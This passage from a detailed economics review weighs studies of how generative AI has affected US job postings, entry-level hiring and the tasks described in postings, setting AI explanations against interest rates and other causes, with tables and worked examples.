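Dodini and Smith estimate that AI lowered total online postings in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. Roughly, if ten points of exposure reduce postings by 8%, postings for the average job, which has about four points, fall by about 3%. But this assumes that AI didn't affect postings for jobs with no exposure, which an event study can't test. If employers used the money they saved on programmers to hire nurses and electricians, total postings might not have fallen at all.

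The 2.6% fall is also a share of online postings, and Lightcast has relatively few ads for construction, farming, building maintenance and personal services. Most of that work has little exposure to AI, so the effect on all hiring in Texas would be smaller than 2.6%. A fall of this size is within the margin of error of the industry estimates by Liu and Webber, who found no decline in total postings where AI adoption was higher.

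The Dallas study doesn't say whether skilled or routine jobs lost more, because the published estimates put programmers, managers and clerical workers together.

### The New York Fed study

Liberty Street Economics used the same Anthropic measure but reached a different conclusion. The New York economists counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.2, and followed postings nationwide from 2018 to 2025. Their equation is close to the basic one above, with a term for each occupation and one for each quarter. They gave more weight to occupations with more postings in 2019.

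Postings for highly exposed occupations fell relative to the others. But the gap started to open before 2022, did not clearly widen faster after ChatGPT's release, and stopped widening after 2023. The economists argue that if AI were gradually replacing people, the gap should have kept growing as AI spread. They say AI may have contributed to the slowdown in hiring, but conclude that it was not the main cause.

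Their case for a pre-trend is good, and it weakens any estimate that treats the whole gap as an effect of ChatGPT. It doesn't rule out a later effect. If a hiring boom had ended by 2023 and AI had then started to reduce demand, the gap could have stayed level as one cause faded and the other grew. But a level gap is easier to explain without AI, because then no two causes have to offset each other.

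### Why the studies disagree

| | Liu and colleagues | Dodini and Smith | Liberty Street Economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2025 | September 2026 | May 2026 |
| Score | Vulnerability to substitution | Anthropic's, based on use | Anthropic's, based on use |
| Cutoff | Median | None; effect per 10 points | 0.2 |
| Main controls | Similar overall exposure | Same industry | Occupation and quarter |
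| Region | United States | Texas | United States |
| Period | 2018 to mid-2025 | To early 2026 | 2018 to 2025 |
| Pre-trend | None found | Not discussed | Yes, from before 2022 |
| Relative fall | 6%, growing to 18% | 5%, growing to about 8% | Stable after 2023 |

Dodini and Smith got similar results when they applied their model to the whole country, so the choice of region is not the reason. The score can't explain the difference between Dallas and New York either, since both studies used Anthropic's.

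The cutoff matters a little. The New York study's comparison group includes medical records technicians, who score nearly 0.05, and would include an occupation that scores 0.19. The Dallas study counts both as partly exposed. If AI had reduced postings for these jobs too, the New York comparison would understate its effect. But the New York economists found similar results with other cutoffs, and including these jobs in the comparison group would not make the fall in postings appear to start before 2022.

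Industry is a better explanation. These invented figures show how a slump in one industry can look like an effect of exposure:

| Industry | Exposed postings | Other postings | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software companies | 100 to 60 | 50 to 30 | 0% |
| Hospitals | 20 to 20 | 200 to 200 | 0% |
| Both together | 120 to 80 | 250 to 230 | −28% |

Software companies cut job postings by 40% for exposed and other jobs alike, while hospitals changed neither. When the two industries are combined, postings for exposed jobs still fall by 28% relative to the rest, because most exposed jobs are at software companies. Comparing jobs within each industry would correctly show no relative decline.

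The New York gap may therefore include a boom and slump in technology and finance that the Dallas method removes. That could explain at least part of the pre-trend, but it can't explain the Dallas result, which remains after the industry slump is removed. The Dallas design is stronger on this point. However, banks and retailers also hired programmers eagerly in 2021 and then stopped, and controlling for industry doesn't remove that.

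Dodini and Smith don't discuss whether their gap was steady before ChatGPT's launch, so readers can't tell how much of the 8% continues an older decline.

### Two more studies of the same data

In *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026) used 368 million Lightcast postings from 2016 to 2025 to compare occupations within the same metropolitan area, industry and month. After November 2022, postings for the most exposed quarter of occupations fell by about 8.6% relative to less exposed ones. They attribute this to ChatGPT's release.

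Their finding supports the Dallas result but also complicates it, because the fall was concentrated in occupations where people actually use language models and was not tied in the same way to what AI can do. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They used Lightcast postings from February 2021 to February 2025 for about 85 groups of occupations, and estimated the single-number equation twice.

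The economists predicted AI adoption from each occupation's exposure to AI. When they measured exposure with the score by Eloundou and colleagues, which rates what AI could do, ten percentage points more predicted adoption went with 2.7% fewer postings. The margin of error ran from an 8% fall to a rise of about 3%, so the effect could not be distinguished from zero. With Anthropic's score, the same difference in adoption went with a statistically significant 11% fall. The economists write in their conclusion that their null results hold with the alternative exposure measure, but this is true for layoffs and not for postings.

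Hartley and colleagues trust the first result more. Firms under pressure to save money may both push staff to use AI and stop hiring, which would make a score based on use high wherever hiring was weak. This worry is reasonable, but a score based on use may also predict the fall better because AI can only replace workers where somebody uses it. Postings alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The contract dates that Raymond and Dillon used for GitHub Copilot come closer, because a firm's review date doesn't depend on its hiring problems.

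The null result is also consistent with a moderate relative decline in postings for graduate jobs. On the scale of Eloundou and colleagues, jobs that usually need a bachelor's degree average 0.47 and jobs that need little preparation average 0.06. For a difference of that size, the estimate by Hartley and colleagues implies that postings for the graduate jobs fell by about 4% relative to the others, with a margin of error from a 10% fall to a 4% rise.

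### The interest-rate argument

Something other than AI appears to have hit exposed occupations first, whether or not AI later reduced demand. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that it was the rise in interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, so they have a stake in the answer, but others can check their data.

Researchers sorted 767 occupations into fifths by the AI exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues and counted 238 million Lightcast postings from September 2019 to August 2025. Postings for the most exposed fifth peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022 and went on to raise them faster than at any time in forty years.

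The timing fits poorly with AI as the cause. ChatGPT did not exist for most of 2022. OpenAI did not let companies build its chat model into their own software until March 2023, and it launched a business version with security guarantees in August. Late in 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses expected to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

Higher interest rates could hurt exposed occupations more than others because of the industries their workers are in. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. For example, a software company that depends on investors' money has to cut its plans when that money becomes expensive.

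The peak alone proves little, because official job openings for the whole economy also peaked in March 2022. The argument depends on exposed postings falling further than others afterwards. On this point, the economists cite early 2020, when exposed postings also fell more than the rest and generative AI could not have been the reason. This is good evidence that exposed occupations can suffer more in a slump, but it isn't evidence about interest rates, because the pandemic caused the 2020 slump and the Federal Reserve was cutting rates at the time.

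If the gap between exposed and other occupations began to open before 2022, as in the New York results, the interest rate rises that began in March 2022 did not start it either, though they may have widened it.

### The reply from Stanford

Iscenko and Curto Millet were responding to a payroll study by three Stanford economists, which found falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The three economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), replied a month later in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They tested the claim that exposed jobs are more sensitive to interest rates and found that, on average, these jobs are less sensitive. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI.

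Both sides cite a 2020 article by Zens and colleagues on how monetary policy affects different workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that interest rate changes most affect people who do easily automated tasks. The Stanford economists obtained the estimates behind it and compared them with scores for AI exposure. Language models often can't do the jobs that older machines could automate, such as factory work, so both sides' statements can be true.

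The reply weakens the interest-rate argument but doesn't refute it. The estimates of rate sensitivity cover broader occupational groups than the AI scores do, and they don't separate young workers from older ones, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. They also predate 2022, so they reflect responses to earlier rate changes. Technology companies may have been much more vulnerable to higher rates in 2022, after two years of rapid hiring when interest rates were low.

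The Stanford economists also split occupations into those more and less sensitive to interest rates. In both groups, young people's employment fell more in the most AI-exposed occupations than in the average occupation, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

However, the economists now attribute at least part of the decline in exposed occupations before 2024 to other causes. Their strictest comparison is between workers at the same firm in the same period, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm, such as expensive credit or the loss of a large customer. With this control, the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024.

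AI is a much more plausible cause of a change that starts in 2024 than of one that starts in late 2022, because by 2024 firms had had time to buy the software and change how they work. A method that tests for a break at the end of 2022 may therefore be testing the wrong date. However, the estimate comes from a comparison within firms, so it leaves out any effect of AI that leads a firm to hire fewer people of every kind.

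### Unemployment claims before and after the launch

Unemployment records provide a check that doesn't depend on job postings. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used each state's monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. For each of 22 broad occupational groups, they divided the number of claimants by the number of people employed, which gives a rough probability that a worker in that group is on benefits.

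People in highly exposed groups, such as computing, usually have a much lower risk than people in groups with little exposure, such as construction. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and it disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. The risk rose for skilled workers in computing, business and finance, and architecture and engineering, and for clerical workers in office support, before employers could have replaced either group with a chatbot.

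The risk then levelled off even as AI spread. Nationally, it ended up close to its pre-pandemic level, so some of the rise was a return to normal after an unusually good period for office workers.

Frank and colleagues also tested the interest-rate explanation. In a model that ignores interest rates, exposed occupations show a large and highly significant deterioration after ChatGPT, which an analyst would have attributed entirely to AI. When the researchers allowed the effect of exposure to vary with the Federal Reserve's policy rate, the deterioration specific to the period after ChatGPT became insignificant and explained almost nothing.

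This is a serious warning about studies that use ChatGPT's launch as their starting date. It is weaker as proof that interest rates were responsible. The data contain only one large rise in rates, and AI spread during the same years, so the model may credit interest rates with effects of anything else that changed around 2022. The researchers name several candidates:

- Technology companies had hired far more people than usual during the pandemic and then reversed course. Postings for software developers peaked in early 2022.
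- From the 2022 tax year, US companies had to spread the cost of research staff, including programmers, over five years instead of deducting it at once. This made technical staff more expensive in the short run.
- Remote and hybrid work changed which jobs employers were willing to give to beginners.

They don't claim to know which mattered most. They also found that, contrary to the national pattern, the risk for computing workers rose after the launch in a few states, including California and Washington. The timing in those states doesn't rule out AI as a cause.

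Unemployment insurance records leave out most new graduates, who have no previous job to claim from, so Frank and colleagues examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to get jobs in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT. They also got fewer of the better-paid jobs in general, which suggests that the market was weak for graduates as a whole, not only for those whose work AI can do.

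A third part of the study used course syllabuses to measure how much of each graduate's education covered tasks that language models can help with. After ChatGPT, graduates with more of this training found work faster, and those who entered highly exposed jobs had higher starting pay, but both effects were small. Students who choose such courses may also differ in other ways. Still, the results don't suggest that employers had stopped valuing these skills.

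### Whether the gap is still growing

Much of this dispute concerns late 2022, but the years since then may be more informative. AI was unlikely to change hiring across the economy within weeks of ChatGPT's release, because models have improved steadily and employers have adopted them gradually. In Texas, two-thirds of surveyed firms used AI in May 2026, up from 40% two years earlier. The lack of a sudden change in job postings in November 2022 is therefore weak evidence against an effect of AI, and a gap that opened early that year, before ChatGPT's release, is weak evidence for one.

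If AI is reducing demand, the gap should widen as more firms use it. If high interest rates caused the gap, it should stop widening, and probably narrow, after the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024. The World Bank estimate grew through the middle of 2025, and the Dallas estimate for existing firms grew from 5–6% in mid-2024 to 8–9% in early 2026. Both increases support the AI explanation, although the Dallas increase is small. The New York gap stayed level, which fits the interest-rate explanation better.

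In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo examined the number of vacancies per job seeker. They used Lightcast postings to divide official industry vacancy counts among occupations. Since 2023, workers in jobs with both high exposure to AI and high adoption of it have had fewer vacancies per job seeker than before the pandemic. For workers with low exposure, the ratio has largely returned to its pre-pandemic level.

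The difference arose because unemployed people in exposed occupations became less likely to find a job relative to others, while the risk of losing a job changed by about the same amount in every group. This helps explain the unemployment claims. Frank and colleagues count everyone still claiming, so the total rises if people take longer to find work, even if no more people lose their jobs.

Weak hiring with few layoffs could mean that firms are using AI to do the work of people who leave, or that they hired enough staff during an earlier boom and are waiting to hire more. Ahn and Carollo report that hiring of the workers most exposed to AI has recently shown signs of recovery, and suggest that employers may have become less uncertain about the economy and about what AI can do. Firms were using more AI during that recovery than before it, so AI is unlikely to have been the only reason hiring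 was weak.

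## Entry-level and senior jobs in skilled occupations

The total number of jobs in an occupation can hide a shift from junior to senior staff. If AI does much of a graduate engineer's work but little of a chief engineer's, companies could hire far fewer graduates while employing nearly as many engineers as before. Résumé and payroll data both suggest such a shift since 2022, but the two broadest comparisons of job postings do not, because junior and senior postings declined together.

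### Why AI might replace beginners first

One explanation, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) suggest in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, is that AI replaces codified knowledge and makes tacit knowledge more useful. Codified knowledge, such as tax rules or the standard equations for flow in an oil reservoir, can be written down and taught. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, as when an engineer who has managed ten oil fields suspects that the model is wrong about the eleventh. Graduates bring mostly codified knowledge, so employers would need fewer of them.

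To test this, the three economists scored occupations on codified and tacit knowledge. The codified score relies mainly on required education, and the tacit score on required experience and on-the-job training. Since late 2022, employment of young workers has grown more slowly in occupations that need more codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers has grown faster in those that need more tacit knowledge. The result for experienced workers holds after allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation, but the result for young workers doesn't, so it may only reflect a weak market for graduates.

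Experiments seem to point the other way, because AI usually helps beginners more than experts. In a customer-support study, for example, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average and by the most for novices. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, explain how employers could still want fewer beginners. In their model, AI changes the demand for junior staff in three ways:

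- Displacement: AI takes over some of the tasks that juniors did.
- Productivity: juniors finish their remaining tasks faster, so the firm needs fewer of them for the same output.
- Reallocation: juniors who use AI take over some of the seniors' simpler tasks, which raises demand for juniors.

Suppose an accounting firm has ten junior auditors. AI takes over tasks that fill a fifth of their time, so the firm needs eight. AI also lets them do their remaining work 25% faster, which reduces the number to 6.4. If the juniors then take over enough of the seniors' work to occupy one more person, the firm needs 7.4 of them, although each produces more than before.

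This calculation holds the firm's output fixed, so it leaves out any extra work that cheaper audits might bring in. The productivity effect can also reverse if a firm can easily substitute one task for another, because it may then use more of the junior work that has become cheaper.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also looked at how people use Claude. In occupations with mostly junior staff, people handed the task over to Claude in more than half of conversations, compared with 40% in occupations with mostly senior staff. This fits their model, but the comparison is between different occupations, not between beginners and experts in the same occupation.

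### Firms that advertise for people to integrate AI

To test the model's main prediction, Hosseini and Lichtinger used job postings to identify which firms used AI and résumés to determine how senior their staff were.

Of 198.8 million US job postings since September 2021, about 603,000 contained terms such as "ChatGPT" or "prompt engineering". The economists used a language model to pick out roughly 132,000 of these in which the employer wanted someone to bring generative AI into the firm's work. They call these integrator jobs. They counted any firm that had posted at least one as an adopter, which gave 10,433 adopters among 281,111 firms. Adopters had 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at the other firms.

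A job posting doesn't prove that a firm uses AI, so the economists also checked how employees described their jobs on LinkedIn. By late 2024, the share of descriptions that mentioned generative AI had risen by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms. Measures of adoption based on postings, including this one, miss informal use of chatbots, so the measured difference between the two groups is probably too small.

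The résumés also came from LinkedIn, through the data company Revelio Labs. Revelio's software gives each position three scores, based on the job itself, the person's work history and the person's age, and uses their average to assign one of seven seniority levels. Hosseini and Lichtinger call the lowest two levels junior and the other five senior. At the average firm, 55% of employees are junior by this measure, so the junior group must include many low-skilled workers as well as beginners in the professions.

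### Fewer juniors at the adopters

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other firms. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had since 2015. The economists also found a relative decline in junior employment of about 9% when they compared juniors with seniors at the same firm.

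The decline in junior employment was concentrated in jobs that AI can do. Between late 2022 and early 2025, junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell by roughly 7% in highly exposed occupations relative to the least exposed ones, while senior employment in highly exposed occupations kept rising relative to the least exposed ones. Exposed tasks also became rarer in these firms' junior postings but not in their senior ones.

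The timing makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI adoption. Junior employment at the adopting firms began to fall in the first quarter of 2023. Before then, only about 30 firms a month had posted their first integrator job, so roughly 95% of the adopters had not yet done so. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut junior hiring in advance, because leaving a post empty is cheaper than laying someone off later. Companies began talking about AI much more in their earnings calls at about that time, but the economists say they can't test this explanation with their data. The early decline could also mean that the firms that later adopted AI were already different in some other way.

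A second comparison deals with this better because it tracks each firm before and after its first integrator posting. In the eight quarters before the posting, junior employment at adopters did not differ significantly from that at other firms. It began to fall about two quarters afterwards and was 8% lower after eight quarters, while senior employment showed no comparable decline. Since firms adopted at different times, a single event such as the rise in interest rates can't easily explain this pattern. But firms may have adopted AI and cut their graduate intake as parts of the same cost-saving plan.

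Most of the decline came from reduced hiring. After 2022, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter relative to other firms, while 1.1 fewer juniors left. Adopters are larger than other firms and hired about 15 juniors a quarter, so hiring fell by about 27%. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop as about 80% because they divide it by the average for all firms, 5.06 hires a quarter.

Even that may be too high, because the estimate compares changes in the number of people hired rather than percentage changes. If junior hiring had fallen by a fifth at every firm, adopters would have lost three hires per quarter and other firms less than one, and the method would have counted the difference as an effect of adoption. The employment estimates avoid this problem by using logarithms.

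### Junior and senior postings fell together

If employers wanted fewer beginners but as many experts, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones. Liberty Street Economics tested this within highly exposed occupations and found no clear divergence from 2018 to 2025. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior postings in the most exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and that junior postings levelled off sooner. (The larger falls that the World Bank study reports for jobs needing little experience compare more and less vulnerable occupations, not junior and senior jobs.)

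These two findings are not fully independent, because both rely on Lightcast's postings and seniority labels. Lightcast's software infers seniority from the job title and job description. "Graduate engineer" and "principal engineer" are easy to classify, but a job titled just "engineer" could be entry-level or senior.

Random labeling errors would make the difference between junior and senior postings look smaller than it is. Suppose junior postings fall from 100 to 80 while senior postings stay at 100, a relative fall of 20%. If the software mislabels a quarter of each group, it counts 85 junior postings (60 correct and 25 wrong) and 95 senior ones (75 correct and 20 wrong), and the relative fall appears to be 11%. Such errors would hide the difference completely only if the labels were no more accurate than a coin toss, so they alone are unlikely to explain the parallel lines.

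A change in what employers mean by a title would be harder to detect. If a company keeps advertising for a "software engineer" but now expects five years of experience instead of two, a label based mainly on the title may still be "junior", even though beginners could no longer get the job.

The résumé and posting results may also both be right. Adopters account for only 16% of the positions in the résumé data, so a 9% fall in their junior staff would reduce total junior employment by less than 1.5%. Postings could fall by more, because hiring has to drop a lot before staff numbers change much. But a shift limited to these firms would be hard to see in national counts.

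### More experience for the same job title

*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) also uses Lightcast postings, but sorts them by required experience. It covers only software developers, and counts jobs requiring three years or less as junior and those requiring four or more as senior. Junior postings fell by about 14% relative to senior ones between the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after.

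The economists found no such break for mechanical engineers, whose work was less exposed to AI, but mechanical engineers also avoided most of the technology industry's slump, which weakens the comparison. In other computing occupations, which are a closer match, junior postings also fell by about 14% relative to senior ones. Westby and colleagues estimate that they fell a further 11% to 13% for software developers. Together, these estimates imply a fall of about 25% for developers, much more than the 14% in the main result. The evidence that junior postings fell relative to senior ones is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they fell.

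Employers also asked for more experience. The average requirement in developer postings rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later. Employers could have advertised more senior titles (extensive change) or asked for more experience under the same titles (intensive change). To separate the two, Westby and colleagues recalculated the average twice, first holding the mix of titles at its earlier level and then holding the requirements at theirs. Higher requirements within titles accounted for about 0.35 years and the change in the mix for about 0.01, so nearly all of the increase was of a kind that a label based on titles could miss.

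The experience cutoff between junior and senior postings also affects how to read the 14% fall. If an employer that used to ask for three years of experience now asks for four, the posting moves from the junior group to the senior group, although the employer still wants one developer. The data contain about two and a half senior postings for every junior one. If ten out of 100 junior postings made this change, there would be 90 junior and 260 senior postings. The ratio of junior to senior postings would fall by 13.5% without any jobs being lost. Those ten jobs would be closed to a graduate without experience whether employers cut them or raised the requirement.

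Earlier research, some of it by Modestino, found that employers raise their requirements when many people are looking for work and lower them when workers are scarce. Technology companies were cutting back in 2023, so they could probably have been choosier about developers even without ChatGPT. But the fall was larger at the biggest employers (about 20%, compared with 13% elsewhere), which are also more likely to adopt AI.

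About 36% of developer postings list no experience requirement, and the main analysis leaves them out. Westby and colleagues trained a program to predict whether these jobs were junior or senior from details such as skills, pay and employer. It was right 74% of the time on postings where the level was known, and including its predictions didn't change the overall pattern.

Junior job postings declined even when they asked for AI or machine-learning skills, falling from 1,915 in October 2022 to 1,029 in October 2024. That is a drop of 46%, though the paper reports 86%. The equivalent senior postings fell by only about 9%.

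The paper also concludes that communication and problem solving matter more in the junior jobs that remain, but its evidence for communication is poor. The economists extended a 13-month trend in a straight line to predict what share of the postings asking for interpersonal communication would be junior. By November 2023 the predicted share was zero and the actual share was 21%, so the large increase they report may only mean that the prediction was bad.

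### Payroll records

Payroll data avoid the problem of labels because they record who is employed and how old each person is. Age is only a rough guide to experience, but most people aged 22 to 25 in a skilled occupation are beginners.

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, and ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score.

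Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

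As in the résumé data, the gap came from hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely to leave or lose their jobs than before, and their rate of leaving fell at least as much as that of young workers in the least exposed occupations.

The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Occupations with a one-standard-deviation higher automation score in Anthropic's data had about 10% lower employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds, about 4% lower for those aged 26 to 30, and almost no difference for those over 50. More complementary use was associated with slightly faster growth for workers in their forties. This pattern is better evidence of AI's role in the decline than the overall gap is, because there is no obvious reason for a general hiring slump to follow how people use Claude.

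### The ageing argument

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that an ordinary slump in hiring could make it look as if employers had become less willing to employ young workers. The youngest age group depends almost entirely on new hires, while older groups also gain workers who age into them.

Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at every age from 22 to 65. In a normal year, 100 people join at 22 and 100 leave after 65. If employers hire nobody for a year and lay nobody off, the 22–25 group loses the 100 people who turn 26 and gains nobody, so it shrinks from 400 to 300. The 26–30 group loses the 100 who turn 31 but gains the 100 who turn 26, so it stays at 500.

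The last two columns of this table show a milder slump, in which employers hire 80 people a year instead of 100:

| Age group | Before | After a one-year freeze | One year at 80% hiring | Four years at 80% hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 400 | 300 (−25%) | 380 (−5%) | 320 (−20%) |
| 26–30 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 31–65 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 |

A fall confined to the youngest workers therefore doesn't prove that employers have become less willing to hire beginners in particular. The payroll shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, and Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away." In the table, a constant shortfall in hiring makes the youngest group shrink a little more each year for four years. The widening gap therefore means that hiring has stayed low, but not necessarily that AI's effect is getting stronger.

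Ageing doesn't explain why hiring fell. A given fall in hiring shrinks the youngest group by the same amount whether AI or interest rates caused it. Ageing alone also doesn't explain a gap between occupations. If exposed and less exposed occupations all cut hiring by a fifth and recruited at the same ages, their youngest groups would shrink equally.

However, occupations exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. In occupations where people start at 18, younger workers move into the 22–25 group as they age, just as workers move into older groups, so a one-year hiring freeze need not shrink it. An equal slump in hiring could therefore open a gap in young workers' employment between graduate jobs and other jobs, even if AI had no effect.

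Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but give two reasons to doubt that it explains their results. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, although the sample of these workers is smaller and more volatile. They also found no meaningful change in the rate at which people aged out of each group. So ageing probably widened the gap but wasn't the whole cause.

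### Education, earlier trends and national surveys

The payroll study presents its results as descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused. Its own checks give three main reasons for caution.

Education matters most for skilled occupations. In the sample that starts in 2018, employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was 18 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduces the difference from 19 points to 6, and it is no longer significant. The adjusted estimates understate AI's effect if AI replaces what people learn at university, but they are closer to the truth if graduates did badly for other reasons, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic.

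The economists also looked separately at occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree. Employment of young workers fell in these jobs overall, but exposure to AI made relatively little difference. Exposure made a clearer difference in occupations where fewer than 30% have a degree, and there the difference extended to workers up to age 30. The evidence from payroll data that AI has reduced entry-level hiring is therefore stronger for less-educated office work than for the professions.

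Earlier trends are the second reason. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had erased the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019. The end of the pandemic boom can explain only the first part of the fall.

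The gap is much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, it was 13 points in ADP's payroll records but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, and the survey figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. ADP's customers in the sample are larger than the typical employer, and young people they didn't hire may have found similar work at smaller firms. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which may explain part of the difference.

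The two sources are much closer for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The survey estimate has a wide margin of error, from 7 to 35 points, but excludes zero. Most of the difference between the sources comes from education, health and public administration. In those sectors, the payroll data show a small gap of 7 points, while the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed.

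## How the tasks described in postings have changed

Counting postings doesn't show how duties have changed, because it treats every advertisement for a financial analyst as the same job. Occupation databases don't show much change either. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) matched occupations between the 2018 and 2022 editions of O*NET and found that about 54% had exactly the same tasks in both. Some of that work may have stayed the same, and some of the task lists had probably not been updated.

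In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang of Purdue University used the text of postings to study whether AI is changing the work inside jobs as well as the number of jobs. They report that since mid-2023 US employers have shifted their advertising away from jobs exposed to AI and described fewer exposed tasks in the jobs they still advertise. Both changes are small. The shift between jobs began too early for AI to explain all of it. The change in duties fits the spread of AI better, but it is much harder to measure.

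### Scoring one posting at a time

Lightcast collected more than 188 million US postings between January 2021 and June 2025, too many to run through a language model. The researchers therefore sorted them into 25,349 cells by occupation, industry and seniority, and drew a random 5% from each cell in every half-year. The resulting sample, which excludes cells with fewer than 20 postings, contains 9.4 million postings.

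A small language model, Llama 3.1, then extracted between three and ten tasks from each posting's title, description and Lightcast list of required skills. The researchers told it to use only duties found in the text and not to guess from the job title. It also matched each task to either a specialised skill, such as a programming language, or a common one, such as communication. A second small model, GPT-5-nano, labelled each task E0, E1 or E2, using the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues. A posting's score is calculated like their beta, except that tasks matched to specialised skills count double.

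For example, the first model extracted seven tasks from an advertisement for a retail sales associate. Four were specialised, such as handling payments, and three were common, such as greeting customers. Specialised tasks count double, so the weights add up to 4 × 2 + 3, or 11. The only exposed task was monitoring stock, a specialised task labelled E2. E2 tasks count for half, so the score is 0.5 × 2/11, or 0.09. The paper gives 0.07, which is the result without double weighting. A posting for a senior technical consultant who would mostly write software scored 0.87.

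The average posting nationally scored 0.396. Finance and insurance had the highest industry average, at 0.584, and hotels and restaurants had the lowest, at 0.239. Mining, oil and gas scored 0.398, almost exactly the national average, perhaps because the industry advertises for both engineers and drilling crews.

GPT-5-nano applied the same standard to postings from 2021 and 2025, so a change in the average reflects a change in what employers wrote rather than an improvement in AI.

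### Separating job mix from task content

To separate extensive change (job mix) from intensive change (task content), Wang, Wei and Wang used a method that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955:

change in average exposure = change in job mix + change in task content + interaction

or, in symbols,

Σ(w₁ − w₀)e₀ + Σw₀(e₁ − e₀) + Σ(w₁ − w₀)(e₁ − e₀)

Here w is a cell's share of all postings, e is its average exposure, and 0 and 1 stand for the earlier and later periods. The job-mix term changes the shares and holds exposure fixed, and the task-content term does the reverse.

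Suppose exposed jobs go from 50% to 40% of postings and their exposure falls from 0.8 to 0.7, while all other jobs stay at 0.2. The average falls from 0.50 to 0.40:

| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Job mix | −0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 | −0.06 |
| Task content | 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.8) | −0.05 |
| Interaction | −0.1 × (0.7 − 0.8) | +0.01 |
| Total | | −0.10 |

The interaction term is positive because the task-content term applies the lower exposure to the 50% of postings that were for exposed jobs in the earlier period, but that share had fallen to 40% by the later period.

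### What changed after mid-2023

The researchers compared each quarter with the average for 2021. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, changes in the mix of jobs accounted for 52% of the difference from that average, changes in task content for 39.5%, and the interaction between the two for 8.5%.

These figures are shares of the sum of the three effects' absolute values, although the paper's abstract describes them as shares of the decline in exposure. In the example above, the same calculation gives 50%, 42% and 8%, even though the interaction made the decline smaller. The 8.5% therefore doesn't show whether the interaction lowered or raised exposure.

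Average exposure fell slightly, from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every posting had seven equally weighted tasks, replacing one E1 task with an E0 task in one posting in ten would produce a fall of that size. From mid-2023, exposure averaged about 0.012 below its 2021 level. Task content contributed roughly 0.005 of that, equivalent to one changed task in about 30 postings.

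A separate regression compared postings from before and after ChatGPT to find out which job characteristics had changed. Those changes accounted for about two-thirds of the fall in average exposure. Nearly all of that share came from the mix of occupations, and remote work played a minor part. Remote postings, which had an average exposure of 0.645 before ChatGPT, dropped from 6.1% to 5.1% of the total. That drop would lower average exposure even if employers were calling people back to the office for reasons unrelated to AI.

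### Senior jobs are more exposed

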